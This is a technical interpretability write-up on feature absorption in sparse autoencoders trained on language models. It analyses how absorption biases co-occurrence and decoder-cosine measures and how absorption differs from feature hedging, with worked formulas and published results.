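The absorption rates in the table pool all tokens, while the earlier ranges give each letter equal weight. In the second row, the pooled rate is well above the average of the per-letter rates, so letters with many tokens must have higher absorption rates.

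The fourth row shows that the rate can be zero just because the parent's latent hardly distinguishes one letter from another. At an L0 of 640, the parent's latent almost always fires when a child's does, but it also fires on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters.

Low absorption rates in sparse ReLU SAEs are misleading for a different reason. When L0 was below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of the tokens that start with their letter, and usually no other latent represented the letter on the remaining tokens. These misses are not absorption, so they don't raise the rate. Cao and colleagues, who also use the first-letter test, treat a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4, which would exclude many such cases.

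ReLU SAEs have the worst absorption scores of any architecture in SAEBench but low rates under the full-absorption criterion, probably because the two metrics treat small contributions differently. If a dictionary has no good latent for a letter, small contributions from many latents make up most of the letter's direction. SAEBench's score counts all of them as absorption, while the full-absorption criterion requires a single latent that supplies at least 40%.

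The other published rates vary widely. Bussmann and colleagues report 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE whose latents can also take negative values. Its SAEBench results at the same layer convert to absorption scores of 0.24 for TopK, 0.25 for JumpReLU (the type used in Gemma Scope, with a separate firing threshold for each latent) and 0.27 for the new design. At layer 14 the scores were between 0.30 and 0.32, and on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, they were between 0.46 and 0.53. Karvonen and colleagues caution that small models may not represent spelling robustly, so the Pythia scores may reflect the model as much as the SAEs.

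Differences of a few hundredths in absorption score between architectures probably mean little. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how well other SAEBench scores distinguish between similar SAEs. On several of them, training with three random seeds produced three different winners. The audit excluded the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring overall quality, so the audit didn't measure that score's noise. The effects of width and sparsity in TopK SAEs are much larger and appear in several independent sets of measurements.

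### What keeps the parent's latent silent

In the two-feature construction, the parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction, which lowers the parent's activation to zero. In trained TopK SAEs, the parent's value usually stays positive but is too small to be selected. *A Geometric View* examined tokens on which a child's latent fired and the parent's did not. At an L0 of 20, the parent's value before the TopK selection was positive, but not among the 20 largest, on 85–96% of these tokens. A randomly chosen latent had a positive value on 2–12% of them.

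In denser dictionaries, with *k* at 80 or more, the parent latent was rarely close to the cutoff. Its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger *k* would not have made it fire on most of these tokens. But its value was still in the top 1–4% of the dictionary, so much of the evidence that the parent is present survives in the encoder until the selection step sets the parent's value to zero.

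Some latents that replace the parent are less specific than the one for "short". In a TopK SAE with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for S missed 682 of the test tokens that start with S. Absorption accounted for 486 of them, and a single latent was responsible for 306. That latent fires on tokens with the letters "st" anywhere in them, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. On tokens such as "stasis", it contributed more of the S direction than the activation vector contained.

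Wider dictionaries spread absorption over more latents. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents at the same L0, an average letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of its absorbed tokens. Adding the "short" latent to the main S latent would close very little of the firing gap for S.

### How far spelling stands in for meaning

Judging whether "dog" refers to an animal is harder than checking its first letter, since the token also occurs in "hot dog". In that case, it may be correct for an "animal" latent not to fire.

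Absorption should also occur in features that represent meaning, because the proofs and toy models don't rely on anything specific to letters. "Dog" implies "animal" just as "short" implies "starts with S", at least when "dog" refers to the animal.

The rates are much less likely to carry over to semantic categories. In the larger test, each letter has about 6,500 tokens on average. Many of these tokens have their own latent, and any of those latents could absorb the letter. Few semantic categories have so many common members. The test also asks the model to spell, which makes the first letter unusually relevant, while the SAEs were trained on ordinary text, where it seldom matters. The concept "animal" is probably useful to the model in many more contexts, so a general latent for it could be more valuable in the dictionary. But words for animals occur with their category in nearly all those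 contexts, so the incentive to absorb remains.

Even when labels are exact, as they are for first letters, the network may use a different concept. For each letter, *A Geometric View* took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched the letter. Most also fired on tokens with the letter near the start. For example, the latent for B fired on "getBean". The model's boundaries for a less simple concept, such as "animal", are likely to be even less certain.

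Direct measurements on semantic categories are scarce. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2 and compares both absorption scores across a range of sparsity levels. The test can therefore be applied beyond spelling, given labelled examples and a probe that can recognise the concept. The WordNet results of Zhang and colleagues concern decoder directions, so they don't show how often a parent latent fails to fire when it should.

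*A Geometric View* also includes 16 word lists, such as weekdays and months, that belong to broader groups such as "time". The lists often had their own latents, but in 60% of cases the list's latent and the group's latent were not nested, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same size. This resembles absorption but is weak evidence for it, because two latents can fail to nest when the narrower one also fires on unrelated tokens, even if the broader one fires on every weekday. The method also selects group latents that cover at least 70% of the group, which rules out large firing gaps.

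*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) provides the broadest evidence beyond spelling. It tests how reliably latents of all kinds fire on text that fits their concept. In 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. Sensitivity was also higher at higher L0, and both trends remained after controlling for how often the latents fire.

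Absorption would produce those trends, but sensitivity reflects misses from any cause. It is also averaged over all latents, including very specific ones that have no children to absorb them. General latents such as "animal" could miss far more often than average, or no more often.

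## What absorption does to co-occurrence measures

If a parent's latent doesn't fire on a child's inputs, any measure of how often the two latents fire together will be too low. The size of the error depends on the measure, the degree of absorption, and what counts as firing. Chanin and colleagues' two-feature toy model, with absorbed share δ, is simple enough that the error can be calculated exactly. The results hold for that model and simple extensions of it, but they are only predictions for trained dictionaries, where features vary in strength and nesting is imperfect.

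### Five measures

Let $a$ be the share of inputs on which the parent's latent fires, $b$ the share on which the child's latent fires, and $c$ the share on which both fire. Four common measures depend only on these numbers.

- Activation coverage is $c/b$, the share of the child latent's firings on which the parent latent also fires. Cao and colleagues describe the usual rule, which accepts two latents as parent and child if their coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.
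- Jaccard overlap is $c/(a+b-c)$. It divides the inputs on which both latents fire by those on which at least one does.
- The phi coefficient is $(c-ab)/\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Independent latents fire together at the rate $ab$, so their phi is zero.
- Pointwise mutual information is $\log(c/ab)$. It is also zero for independent latents, and positive for latents that fire together more often than chance predicts.

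Activation cosine also takes account of how strongly the latents fire. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the activations of the parent's and child's latents, and $E$ is the average over all inputs, it is

$$\frac{E[z_1 z_2]}{\sqrt{E[z_1^2]\,E[z_2^2]}}.$$

### One parent and one child

In the construction, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 − δ on the child's inputs, and every other activation is 1 or 0. As before, the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the parent and child occur together with probability $p_{11}$, and neither occurs with probability $p_{00}$.

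For any δ below 1, the parent's latent still fires on every input that contains the parent, so $a = p_{10}+p_{11}$ and $b = c = p_{11}$. At δ = 1, $a$ drops to $p_{10}$ and $c$ drops to zero. For the activation cosine, the three averages are $E[z_1z_2] = p_{11}(1-\delta)$, $E[z_1^2] = p_{10}+p_{11}(1-\delta)^2$ and $E[z_2^2] = p_{11}$.

The table uses $p_{11} = 0.05$, $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{00} = 0.75$, the same rates as the toy model on which Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE. Logarithms are natural, so log 4 is 1.39.

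| Measure | Formula for δ below 1 | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap | $\frac{p_{11}}{p_{10}+p_{11}}$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Phi coefficient | $\sqrt{\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{(p_{10}+p_{11})(1-p_{11})}}$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Pointwise mutual information | $\log\frac{1}{p_{10}+p_{11}}$ | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | −∞ |
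| Activation cosine | $(1-\delta)\sqrt{\frac{p_{11}}{p_{10}+p_{11}(1-\delta)^2}}$ | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 |

The four yes-or-no measures don't change until the parent's latent stops firing, and then they drop sharply. Phi goes from positive to $-\sqrt{p_{10}\,p_{11}/((1-p_{10})(1-p_{11}))}$, because the latents now fire together less often than independent latents would.

Activation cosine declines steadily instead. In one of the toy runs, absorption stopped at δ = 0.78, where the cosine is about 0.11. Two independent latents that fired at strength 1 on 25% and 5% of inputs would have the same cosine, because activations are never negative and some joint firings happen by chance. By this measure, the parent and child are no more similar than two independent latents, although the parent's latent still fires on some of the child's inputs. Subtracting each latent's mean activation before taking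 the cosine gives the correlation coefficient, which matches phi at both ends and crosses zero near δ = 0.79.

So under partial absorption the yes-or-no measures are the more reliable ones, and under complete absorption all five fail.

### What counts as firing

Weak activations are often noise, so many researchers count a latent as firing only above some cutoff. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a cutoff of 1.5 when they looked for groups of latents that fire together in GPT-2 small. With a cutoff of $t$ in the construction, the parent's latent counts as firing on the child's inputs only while $1-\delta > t$, so coverage falls to zero at $\delta = 1 - t$ instead of at $\delta = 1$. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, a half-absorbed pair has zero coverage.

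The construction assumes that the parent's latent normally fires at strength 1. For a real latent, the collapse point depends on the cutoff divided by the latent's usual activation. A cutoff of 1.5 puts the collapse at δ = 0.9 for a parent latent that usually fires at 15, but at δ = 0.5 for one that usually fires at 3. Two equally absorbed pairs in the same dictionary can therefore get opposite results. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) calibrates a separate cutoff for each latent, which should reduce this inconsistency but doesn't remove the collapse.

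Variation in strength makes the collapse more gradual. In the toy run that reached δ = 0.78, three sample inputs had both features. Two of them count as joint firings at a cutoff of zero, and one does at a cutoff of 0.2.

Cao and colleagues warn that a cutoff of zero can mistake a weak, incidental activation for a real one. In one of their SAEs, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those political words passed the coverage test as its child. A higher cutoff would reject that pair, but also a genuine child whose parent's latent still fires at 0.22 after partial absorption. In both cases the parent's latent fires weakly on the child's inputs, so a cutoff alone can't separate them.

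### Rare latents

Few latents fire on a quarter of all inputs. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents with an L0 of 59, the average latent fires on about 0.4% of tokens. Suppose a parent is present on 1% of tokens and its child on 0.01%. Without absorption, coverage is 1 and phi is 0.10, but Jaccard overlap is 0.01, because for a nested pair it equals the child's rate divided by the parent's. Complete absorption lowers the overlap to zero, a change few researchers would notice.

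Jaccard overlap is a poor detector of parents and children even without absorption. Clarke and colleagues chose it partly to discount pairs in which one latent fires on everything the other does and more, as a parent does with its child when nothing is absorbed. Overlap is also low for rare latents by chance alone. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to look for latents in one dictionary that have no counterpart in another, and treats a best match below 0.1 as a sign of novelty. Random sets of firings, matched to the latents for rarity, routinely fell below 0.1 too, so the paper uses them as a baseline. This baseline corrects for chance but can't restore joint firings that absorption has removed.

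In the rare pair, complete absorption lowers phi from 0.10 to −0.001. In Levinson's baseline SAE for GPT-2 large, absolute phi averaged about 0.0023 across roughly 209 million pairs of latents. The absorbed pair would therefore look less related than average, and its negative sign would not stand out.

When two latents never fire together in a sample, their pointwise mutual information is minus infinity, whatever the sample size. The raw count can be more informative, because it can be compared with the count expected by chance. Levinson counted joint firings over 35 million tokens. In a sample of that size, independent latents with the rates of the rare pair would fire together about 35 times, so a count of zero would be strong evidence that something prevents them from firing together. In a sample of 2 million tokens, like one that Clarke and colleagues used, the expected count is two,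 so a count of zero could easily be due to chance.

Even when data show convincingly that two latents never fire together, the cause could be that their concepts exclude each other, as Monday excludes Tuesday, or that one latent has absorbed the other. To find related latents, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which gives each pair a positive coupling if they tend to fire together and a negative one if they tend not to. Latents that each cover a separate stretch of one curved concept get negative couplings, so the researchers look for strong couplings of either sign. This method could also flag an absorbed pair as related, but it wouldn't show that one concept includes the other.

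Clarke and colleagues compared GPT-2 small dictionaries with 768 to 49,152 latents and found that same-token co-occurrence fell steadily as width increased. They took this as reassuring evidence that researchers can interpret more latents independently in wider dictionaries. Finer-grained latents could explain the fall, but so could absorption, which also increases with width in the first-letter tests. The co-occurrence counts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

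Levinson's *MetaSAEs* adds a training penalty on decoder directions that a small set of shared directions can easily reconstruct, and interprets a 7.5% drop in average absolute phi as a sign that latents blend fewer concepts. Absorption would also lower this average, even though it blends concepts, since it reduces the rare pair's absolute phi from 0.10 to 0.001. Absorption is the less likely explanation here because the penalty should discourage directions that mix parent and child, and because scores on a separate test of how well short descriptions fit the latents improved by 7.6%. Without that test, the drop in phi would be weak evidence of less blending.

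### A parent with many children

Most parents have more than one child, and some of the children's latents may not absorb the parent. Suppose the parent is again present on 25% of inputs and has four children that never occur together, each present on 5% of inputs. The parent occurs without any of them on the remaining 5%. If two of the child latents completely absorb the parent, the parent's latent fires on only 15% of inputs.

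| Measure | All four children, no absorption | Two absorbing children | Two other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 1.39 | −∞ | 1.90 |
| Activation cosine | 0.45 | 0 | 0.58 |

All four children have the same relation to the parent in the network, but in the dictionary two of them now look unrelated to it and the other two look more closely related than they are. The scores of the second two rise because the parent's latent fires on fewer other inputs, so the inputs it shares with each of them make up a larger part of its total. For a nested pair, phi depends on both latents' firing rates, and here it rises by more than a third even though the children's own firing doesn't change. Levinson notes that changes in how often latents fire don't by themselves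 change phi, which is true of independent latents but not of nested ones.

If a researcher ranked the four children by similarity to the parent, the order would reflect only the dictionary. The order would change if a second training run produced a different set of absorbing latents.

In this model, absorption doesn't affect how often siblings fire together, because the child latents' encoders stay the same. But siblings that rarely fire together are only weakly linked to begin with. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looks for "feature families" in which the children fire with their parent but rarely with each other, and links latents by their strongest co-occurrences. A child whose latent has absorbed the parent loses its link to the parent and has no strong sibling links to replace it.

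These contrasts are less clear in trained dictionaries. For example, the absorbing "st" latent often fires on tokens that don't start with S, so its coverage would be only 0.56 even with a perfect S latent, and absorption lowers it further.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* provides some evidence that missing joint firings in real dictionaries are associated with absorption. For each dictionary, it measured how often the parent's latent failed to fire on a letter's tokens while another latent that favours the letter fired. This share had a correlation of 0.95 with the absorption rate, compared with 0.15 for the plain miss rate, which also counts tokens where no other latent represents the letter. Part of the first correlation follows from how the measures are defined, since the test for absorption also requires a replacement latent to fire.

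### Same token or same stretch of text

A looser measure counts two latents as co-occurring if they fire near each other. In an early example, *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document. Two latents co-occurred if each had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block.

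They compared five coefficients, including phi and Jaccard overlap, and found that groups of latents based on phi best matched groups based on decoder directions. The other three were the Dice coefficient, $2c/(a+b)$, the overlap coefficient, $c/\min(a,b)$, and simple matching, the share of cases in which both latents fire or neither does. In the example with one child, measured over single tokens, complete absorption lowers Dice from 0.33 to 0 and overlap from 1 to 0. Simple matching drops only from 0.80 to 0.75, because it counts tokens where neither latent fires as agreement, and rare latents are inactive on nearly all tokens.

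In a block, the parent's latent can miss the child's token and still fire on a neighbouring one. Suppose absorption is complete and the parent's latent fires on a share $p_{10}$ of the other tokens, regardless of what is nearby. The probability that it fires at least once on the other 255 tokens is

$$1-(1-p_{10})^{255}.$$

For the rare pair, with $p_{10} = 0.0099$, this is 0.92. Coverage appears to have recovered from 0, but it would be about as high for any unrelated latent. Phi, which allows for chance, is about 0.05 over such blocks without absorption and practically zero with it. Spelling is probably close to this case, since a passage that contains "short" is hardly more likely than any other to contain more words that start with S.

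When two concepts share a topic, their latents can still fire in the same block or sentence more often than chance, even if absorption stops them from firing on the same token. Suppose an "animal" latent fires on one token in a thousand overall, but on one in a hundred in passages about dogs. Even if the "dog" latent has completely absorbed "animal", the "animal" latent will fire somewhere in about 92% of the blocks that mention a dog, compared with at most 23% of all blocks. In 20-token sentences, it will fire in about 17% of those that mention a dog and at most 2% of all sentences. The shorter window recovers fewer of the missing joint firings, but the ratio to the chance rate is higher.

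Counting co-occurrence within a window recovers a shared topic, which is a weaker relation than the one between parent and child. A latent for "leash" might appear near "dog" as often as one for "animal" does, although a dog isn't a kind of leash. Counting within a window generally can't distinguish these cases, whereas counting on the same token can if the dictionary is faithful.

This also limits what can be concluded from the agreement Li and colleagues found between latents' co-occurrence and the similarity of their decoder directions. A parent and an absorbing child with similar directions can both fire within the same 256-token window, so a windowed measure may score them as related even if they never fire on the same token. Li and colleagues also found that latents with similar directions tended to have higher phi, but less so at layer 0 than at layer 12. This would be expected if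 the window mainly detects topics, because many early-layer latents represent single tokens, which are less likely to share a topic.

Later researchers have counted co-occurrence over units of very different sizes. Clarke and colleagues use single tokens and measure Jaccard overlap, while Levinson uses single tokens and measures phi. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve count by sentence in a biology textbook in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026). A latent is present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds its own cutoff, and present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence within it. They compute Jaccard overlap at each level. Larger units give an absorbed parent's latent more chances to fire elsewhere in the unit, so the same pair of latents can look unrelated in the sentence graph and closely related in the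 chapter graph.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, count co-occurrence within whole documents. Their main measure is pointwise mutual information divided by $-\log c$, which keeps it between −1 and 1. They also considered the larger of the two conditional probabilities, which equals coverage when the child's latent is the rarer one. They preferred normalized mutual information because so many pairs had a high conditional probability that it was hard to choose a cutoff. Counting over whole documents would produce this problem, since a common latent fires somewhere in most of them.

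Jiang and colleagues looked for surprising links between concepts, such as offensive language and mentions of religion. They found that some pairs of latents co-occur in documents mostly because both fire on the same token or on consecutive ones, and they suggest filtering out these pairs as trivial. The filter would remove a parent latent and its child if the parent fired whenever the child did. After complete absorption, the two never fire on the same token, so the pair could get through the filter and be mistaken for a surprising link.

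## What absorption does to direction-based measures

While absorption lowers co-occurrence scores, it raises the similarity of decoder directions. The two-feature construction gives the exact size of this second error too.

### Decoder and encoder cosines

Decoder cosine is the dot product of two latents' decoder directions, divided by the product of their lengths. In the construction by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's decoder direction is $f_1$ and the child's is $f_2 + \delta f_1$. Their dot product is δ and their lengths are 1 and $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the decoder cosine is

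$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}.$$

The cosine rises from 0 without absorption to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, when absorption is complete. For small δ it is nearly equal to δ, so even a little absorption raises it noticeably. In the two toy SAEs where absorption stopped at 0.78 and 0.33, the formula gives cosines of 0.62 and 0.31. The true features were perpendicular in both, so a faithful dictionary would have given a cosine of 0.

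The encoder directions are $f_1 - \delta f_2$ for the parent and $f_2$ for the child. Their cosine is

$$-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},$$

which falls from 0 to −0.71. By this measure, absorption makes the two latents look opposed.

The encoder and decoder cosines have opposite signs because the encoder has to compensate for the overlap in the decoder. For exact reconstruction, each latent's encoder must respond to its own decoder direction and be perpendicular to the other latent's. The construction meets this condition at every δ, since $(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$. When the child's decoder direction tilts towards the parent, the parent's encoder must tilt away from the child to stay perpendicular to it. For two latents in a plane, this always makes the two cosines equal in size and opposite in sign.

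The same pattern can arise without absorption. Suppose a network represents two features at an angle of 45° and never uses both at once. A faithful SAE for this network could have exactly the same weights as the construction at δ = 1. The weights alone therefore can't show whether the network's features are similar or the SAE has blended two perpendicular ones.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) adds a training penalty to discourage duplicate latents, such as several for "dog". The penalty pushes each latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to every other latent's decoder direction. In the construction, the penalty is zero for the pair at every δ, so it wouldn't discourage absorption there.

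Encoder cosines are also less well determined than decoder cosines. Once the parent's latent is inactive on the child's inputs, subtracting more of the child's direction from its encoder does not change its activations. An encoder direction of $f_1 - 2f_2$ would work as well as $f_1 - f_2$, but the cosine would be −0.89 instead of −0.71.

Researchers mostly compare decoder directions. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue for using them to find redundant latents, because a latent's decoder direction specifies what it represents, while its activation specifies only how much of that is present. This is a sensible way to find near-duplicates, but after absorption the child latent's decoder direction also includes the parent concept.

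### The measures side by side

The table combines these cosines with the co-occurrence scores for the same pair, where the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%.

| Measure | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Activation cosine | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Decoder cosine | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Encoder cosine | 0 | −0.45 | −0.71 |

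Activation cosine and decoder cosine move in opposite directions as δ increases, and cross at a δ of about one third, where both are 0.32. Because they differ in the faithful dictionary but agree in a partly absorbed one, agreement between them is not evidence that a dictionary is faithful. Averaging them hides most of the change without correcting it. The average is 0.22 without absorption, 0.34 at the halfway point and 0.35 at the end.

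Two latents that never fire together and have a high decoder cosine are not necessarily an absorbed pair, because mutually exclusive concepts such as Monday and Tuesday can also have similar directions.

### Siblings and deeper hierarchies

Two children that absorb the same parent both gain its direction. If each takes over a share δ, their decoder directions are $f_2 + \delta f_1$ and $f_3 + \delta f_1$, and the cosine between them is

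$$\frac{\delta^2}{1+\delta^2}.$$

This is 0.2 at δ = 0.5 and 0.5 at δ = 1, although the siblings' own features are perpendicular and may never occur together. Their encoder directions remain perpendicular.

In the earlier example, a parent has four children, two of which absorb it completely. Those two have a decoder cosine of 0.71 with the parent and 0.5 with each other. The other two have a cosine of 0 with the parent and with every sibling. Grouping latents by decoder direction would put the parent with the two absorbing children, while grouping by co-occurrence would put it with the other two.

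The decoder cosine of 0.5 equals the cosine between the activation vectors for the two siblings' inputs, $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 + f_3$. After complete absorption, a child's decoder direction matches the whole activation vector of its inputs, so decoder cosine measures similarity between the inputs instead of between the features that distinguish them.

The effect accumulates over several levels. Suppose "animal", "dog" and "poodle" have perpendicular features $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ of equal strength, and each latent completely absorbs the features above it. The decoder directions are then $f_1$, $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2 + f_3$. The "poodle" latent has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with "animal" and $2/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.82, with "dog". In general, the cosine between level $k$ and a lower level $n$, counting from the top, is $\sqrt{k/n}$.

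The cosine between neighbouring levels therefore rises with depth, from 0.71 at the top to 0.82 one level further down and 0.87 after that, even though each step adds a perpendicular feature of the same size. A researcher who applied one cosine threshold to the whole dictionary would accept deep parent-child pairs more readily than shallow ones. With a threshold of 0.75, they would accept "poodle" as a kind of "dog" but miss that "dog" is a kind of "animal".

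The encoder cosines are different again. The encoders are $f_1 - f_2$ for "animal", $f_2 - f_3$ for "dog" and $f_3$ for "poodle", so "animal" has a cosine of −0.5 with "dog" and 0 with "poodle".

### When a small cosine hides complete absorption

These figures assume that parent and child features are equally strong. Suppose instead that the child's own feature is $m$ times as strong as the parent's, so the input is $f_1 + m f_2$. A latent that completely absorbs the parent then has a decoder direction along $f_1 + m f_2$, and its cosine with the parent is

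$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m^2}}.$$

The cosine is 0.89 for a child that adds little to its parent ($m = 0.5$), 0.32 for $m = 3$, and 0.10 for $m = 10$. The parent's latent is equally inactive on the child's inputs in all three cases.

A cosine of 0.12 for the "short" latent would make $m$ about 8, so the rest of the word's representation would be about eight times as strong as the part that encodes its first letter. An equally strong child that had absorbed only 12% of its parent could produce the same cosine, but then the main S latent would still have fired on "short".

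The activation strengths provide a check on this estimate. With decoder directions of equal length, the model predicts that the child's latent fires 8.3 times as strongly as a perfect parent latent would. Chanin and colleagues observed a ratio of about 5. The main S latent has a cosine of only about 0.6 with the probe direction, so it has to fire more strongly than a perfect one to contribute the same amount along that direction. This lowers the predicted ratio to 8.3 × 0.6, or about 5.

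Cosines among absorbing latents in the first-letter test usually range from 0.05 to 0.15. Complete absorption would imply an $m$ of about 20 at the low end of that range and about 7 at the high end.

Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of around 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.12 is well above chance. A parent at 0.12 would still be easy to miss in a list of nearest neighbours, because it would probably rank below many other latents. In the BatchTopK dictionaries that Jin, Wang and colleagues trained on layer 12 of the same model for *C²R* (2026), the average latent had a cosine of 0.33 with its closest neighbour.

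The sibling effect fades even faster as $m$ grows. Two completely absorbing siblings have a cosine of $1/(1+m^2)$, which is 0.8 at $m = 0.5$ but only about 0.014 at $m = 8.3$. Decoder cosine should therefore exaggerate similarity most in families whose members differ little from their parent, and hardly at all among words that share a first letter.

Small cosines can also matter in combination. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* describes this for latents in successive layers, where two latents can jointly activate a third even if neither has a high cosine with it. The same problem arises when several latents together absorb one parent.

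### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* describes how features blend in dictionaries with too few latents. If a feature without its own latent is correlated with one that has a latent, training mixes part of the missing feature into that latent. This blending also distorts decoder cosine.

The simplest example is an SAE with one latent, trained on data with two perpendicular features. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and the child on one in five of those. After training, the latent represented a mixture of about four parts parent to one part child, and the mixture was roughly the same in its encoder and decoder.

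A short calculation reproduces this ratio. Ignore biases and the sparsity penalty, and give the latent one direction for both encoder and decoder, $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. Reconstruction error is lowest when the direction captures as much of the inputs' squared length as possible, which means maximizing

$$p_{10}\cos^2\theta + p_{11}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

The maximum is at $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. With $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, the child's part is 0.24 times the parent's, close to the observed ratio of one quarter.

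A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove this mixture. The child occurs only with the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the second feature can also occur alone, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. In toy runs, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 prevented it, but 0.001 did not. If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing one. Hedging can therefore push a direction towards a related concept or away from it.

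The two faults leave different marks on the weights when the features are nested:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child have its own latent? | Yes | No |
| Parent's encoder | Subtracts the child's direction | Adds the child's direction |
| Parent's decoder | Unchanged | Adds the child's direction |
| Main cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| As the dictionary gets wider | Usually worse | Usually better |

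Hedging requires only that features be correlated, whereas absorption in its standard form requires them to be nested, meaning that one implies the other. In *Feature Hedging*, an SAE given a second latent recovered both features perfectly in the two cases where they were correlated but not nested. For nested features, a second latent removes the cause of hedging but makes absorption possible.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the extra latents on the same text. They measured how far the original latents' decoder directions had shifted, relative to the copy, along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. They reasoned that a latent whose direction included part of a missing feature should lose that part once the feature gets its own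 latent. They used decoders because a new child latent that absorbs its parent should change only the parent's encoder.

On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to fire on references to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an attribute used to link stylesheets and other files.

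Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. If the decoder directions for a general concept change as the dictionary grows, the cause may be either effect or both. Comparing encoder and decoder directions can help separate the two effects in toy models, where the true features are known. In a language model, the true features are unknown, so the child feature's direction has to come from another source, such as a probe.

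### Decoder cosine as a sign of merged concepts

Some researchers use decoder cosine to judge whole dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues find each latent's highest decoder cosine with any other latent and average the results. They interpret a high average as a sign of feature composition, in which an SAE uses one latent for a combination such as "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". By this measure, their Matryoshka SAEs had considerably less composition than the alternatives. Cao and colleagues use the same score.

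They supported this with a second test, training a small SAE on the decoder directions of each dictionary. If the directions share components, the small SAE should reconstruct them well. For the largest dictionaries, it explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK directions and 42% in Matryoshka directions.

Both tests detect shared directions but don't show why they are shared. If "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular and equally strong, a "red triangle" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each, the same as the cosine between a completely absorbed child and its parent. Hedging, duplicate latents and concepts that really are similar can also raise the average. Bussmann and colleagues could interpret high similarity between parents and children as absorption in their toy model because they knew the true directions, but they didn't know them for Gemma 2 2B.

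Jin and colleagues report this average alongside first-letter absorption for a range of SAEs. The SAEs below all had 100 active latents per token, and the Gemma 2 2B results are from layer 12.

| SAE and language model | Average highest decoder cosine | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Matryoshka, Gemma 2 2B | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| OrtSAE, Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
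| C²R, Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| C²R applied to all pairs, Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| BatchTopK, Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| BatchTopK, Qwen3 8B | 0.27 | 0.007 |

OrtSAE, which penalizes cosine similarity between decoder directions during training, has about half the average cosine of the Matryoshka SAE but twice its absorption rate. The difference in absorption is larger than the uncertainty over five training runs. C²R, Jin and colleagues' own method, penalizes the activations of latents with similar decoder directions. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.03, but the average cosine rose to 0.57 and reconstruction got worse.

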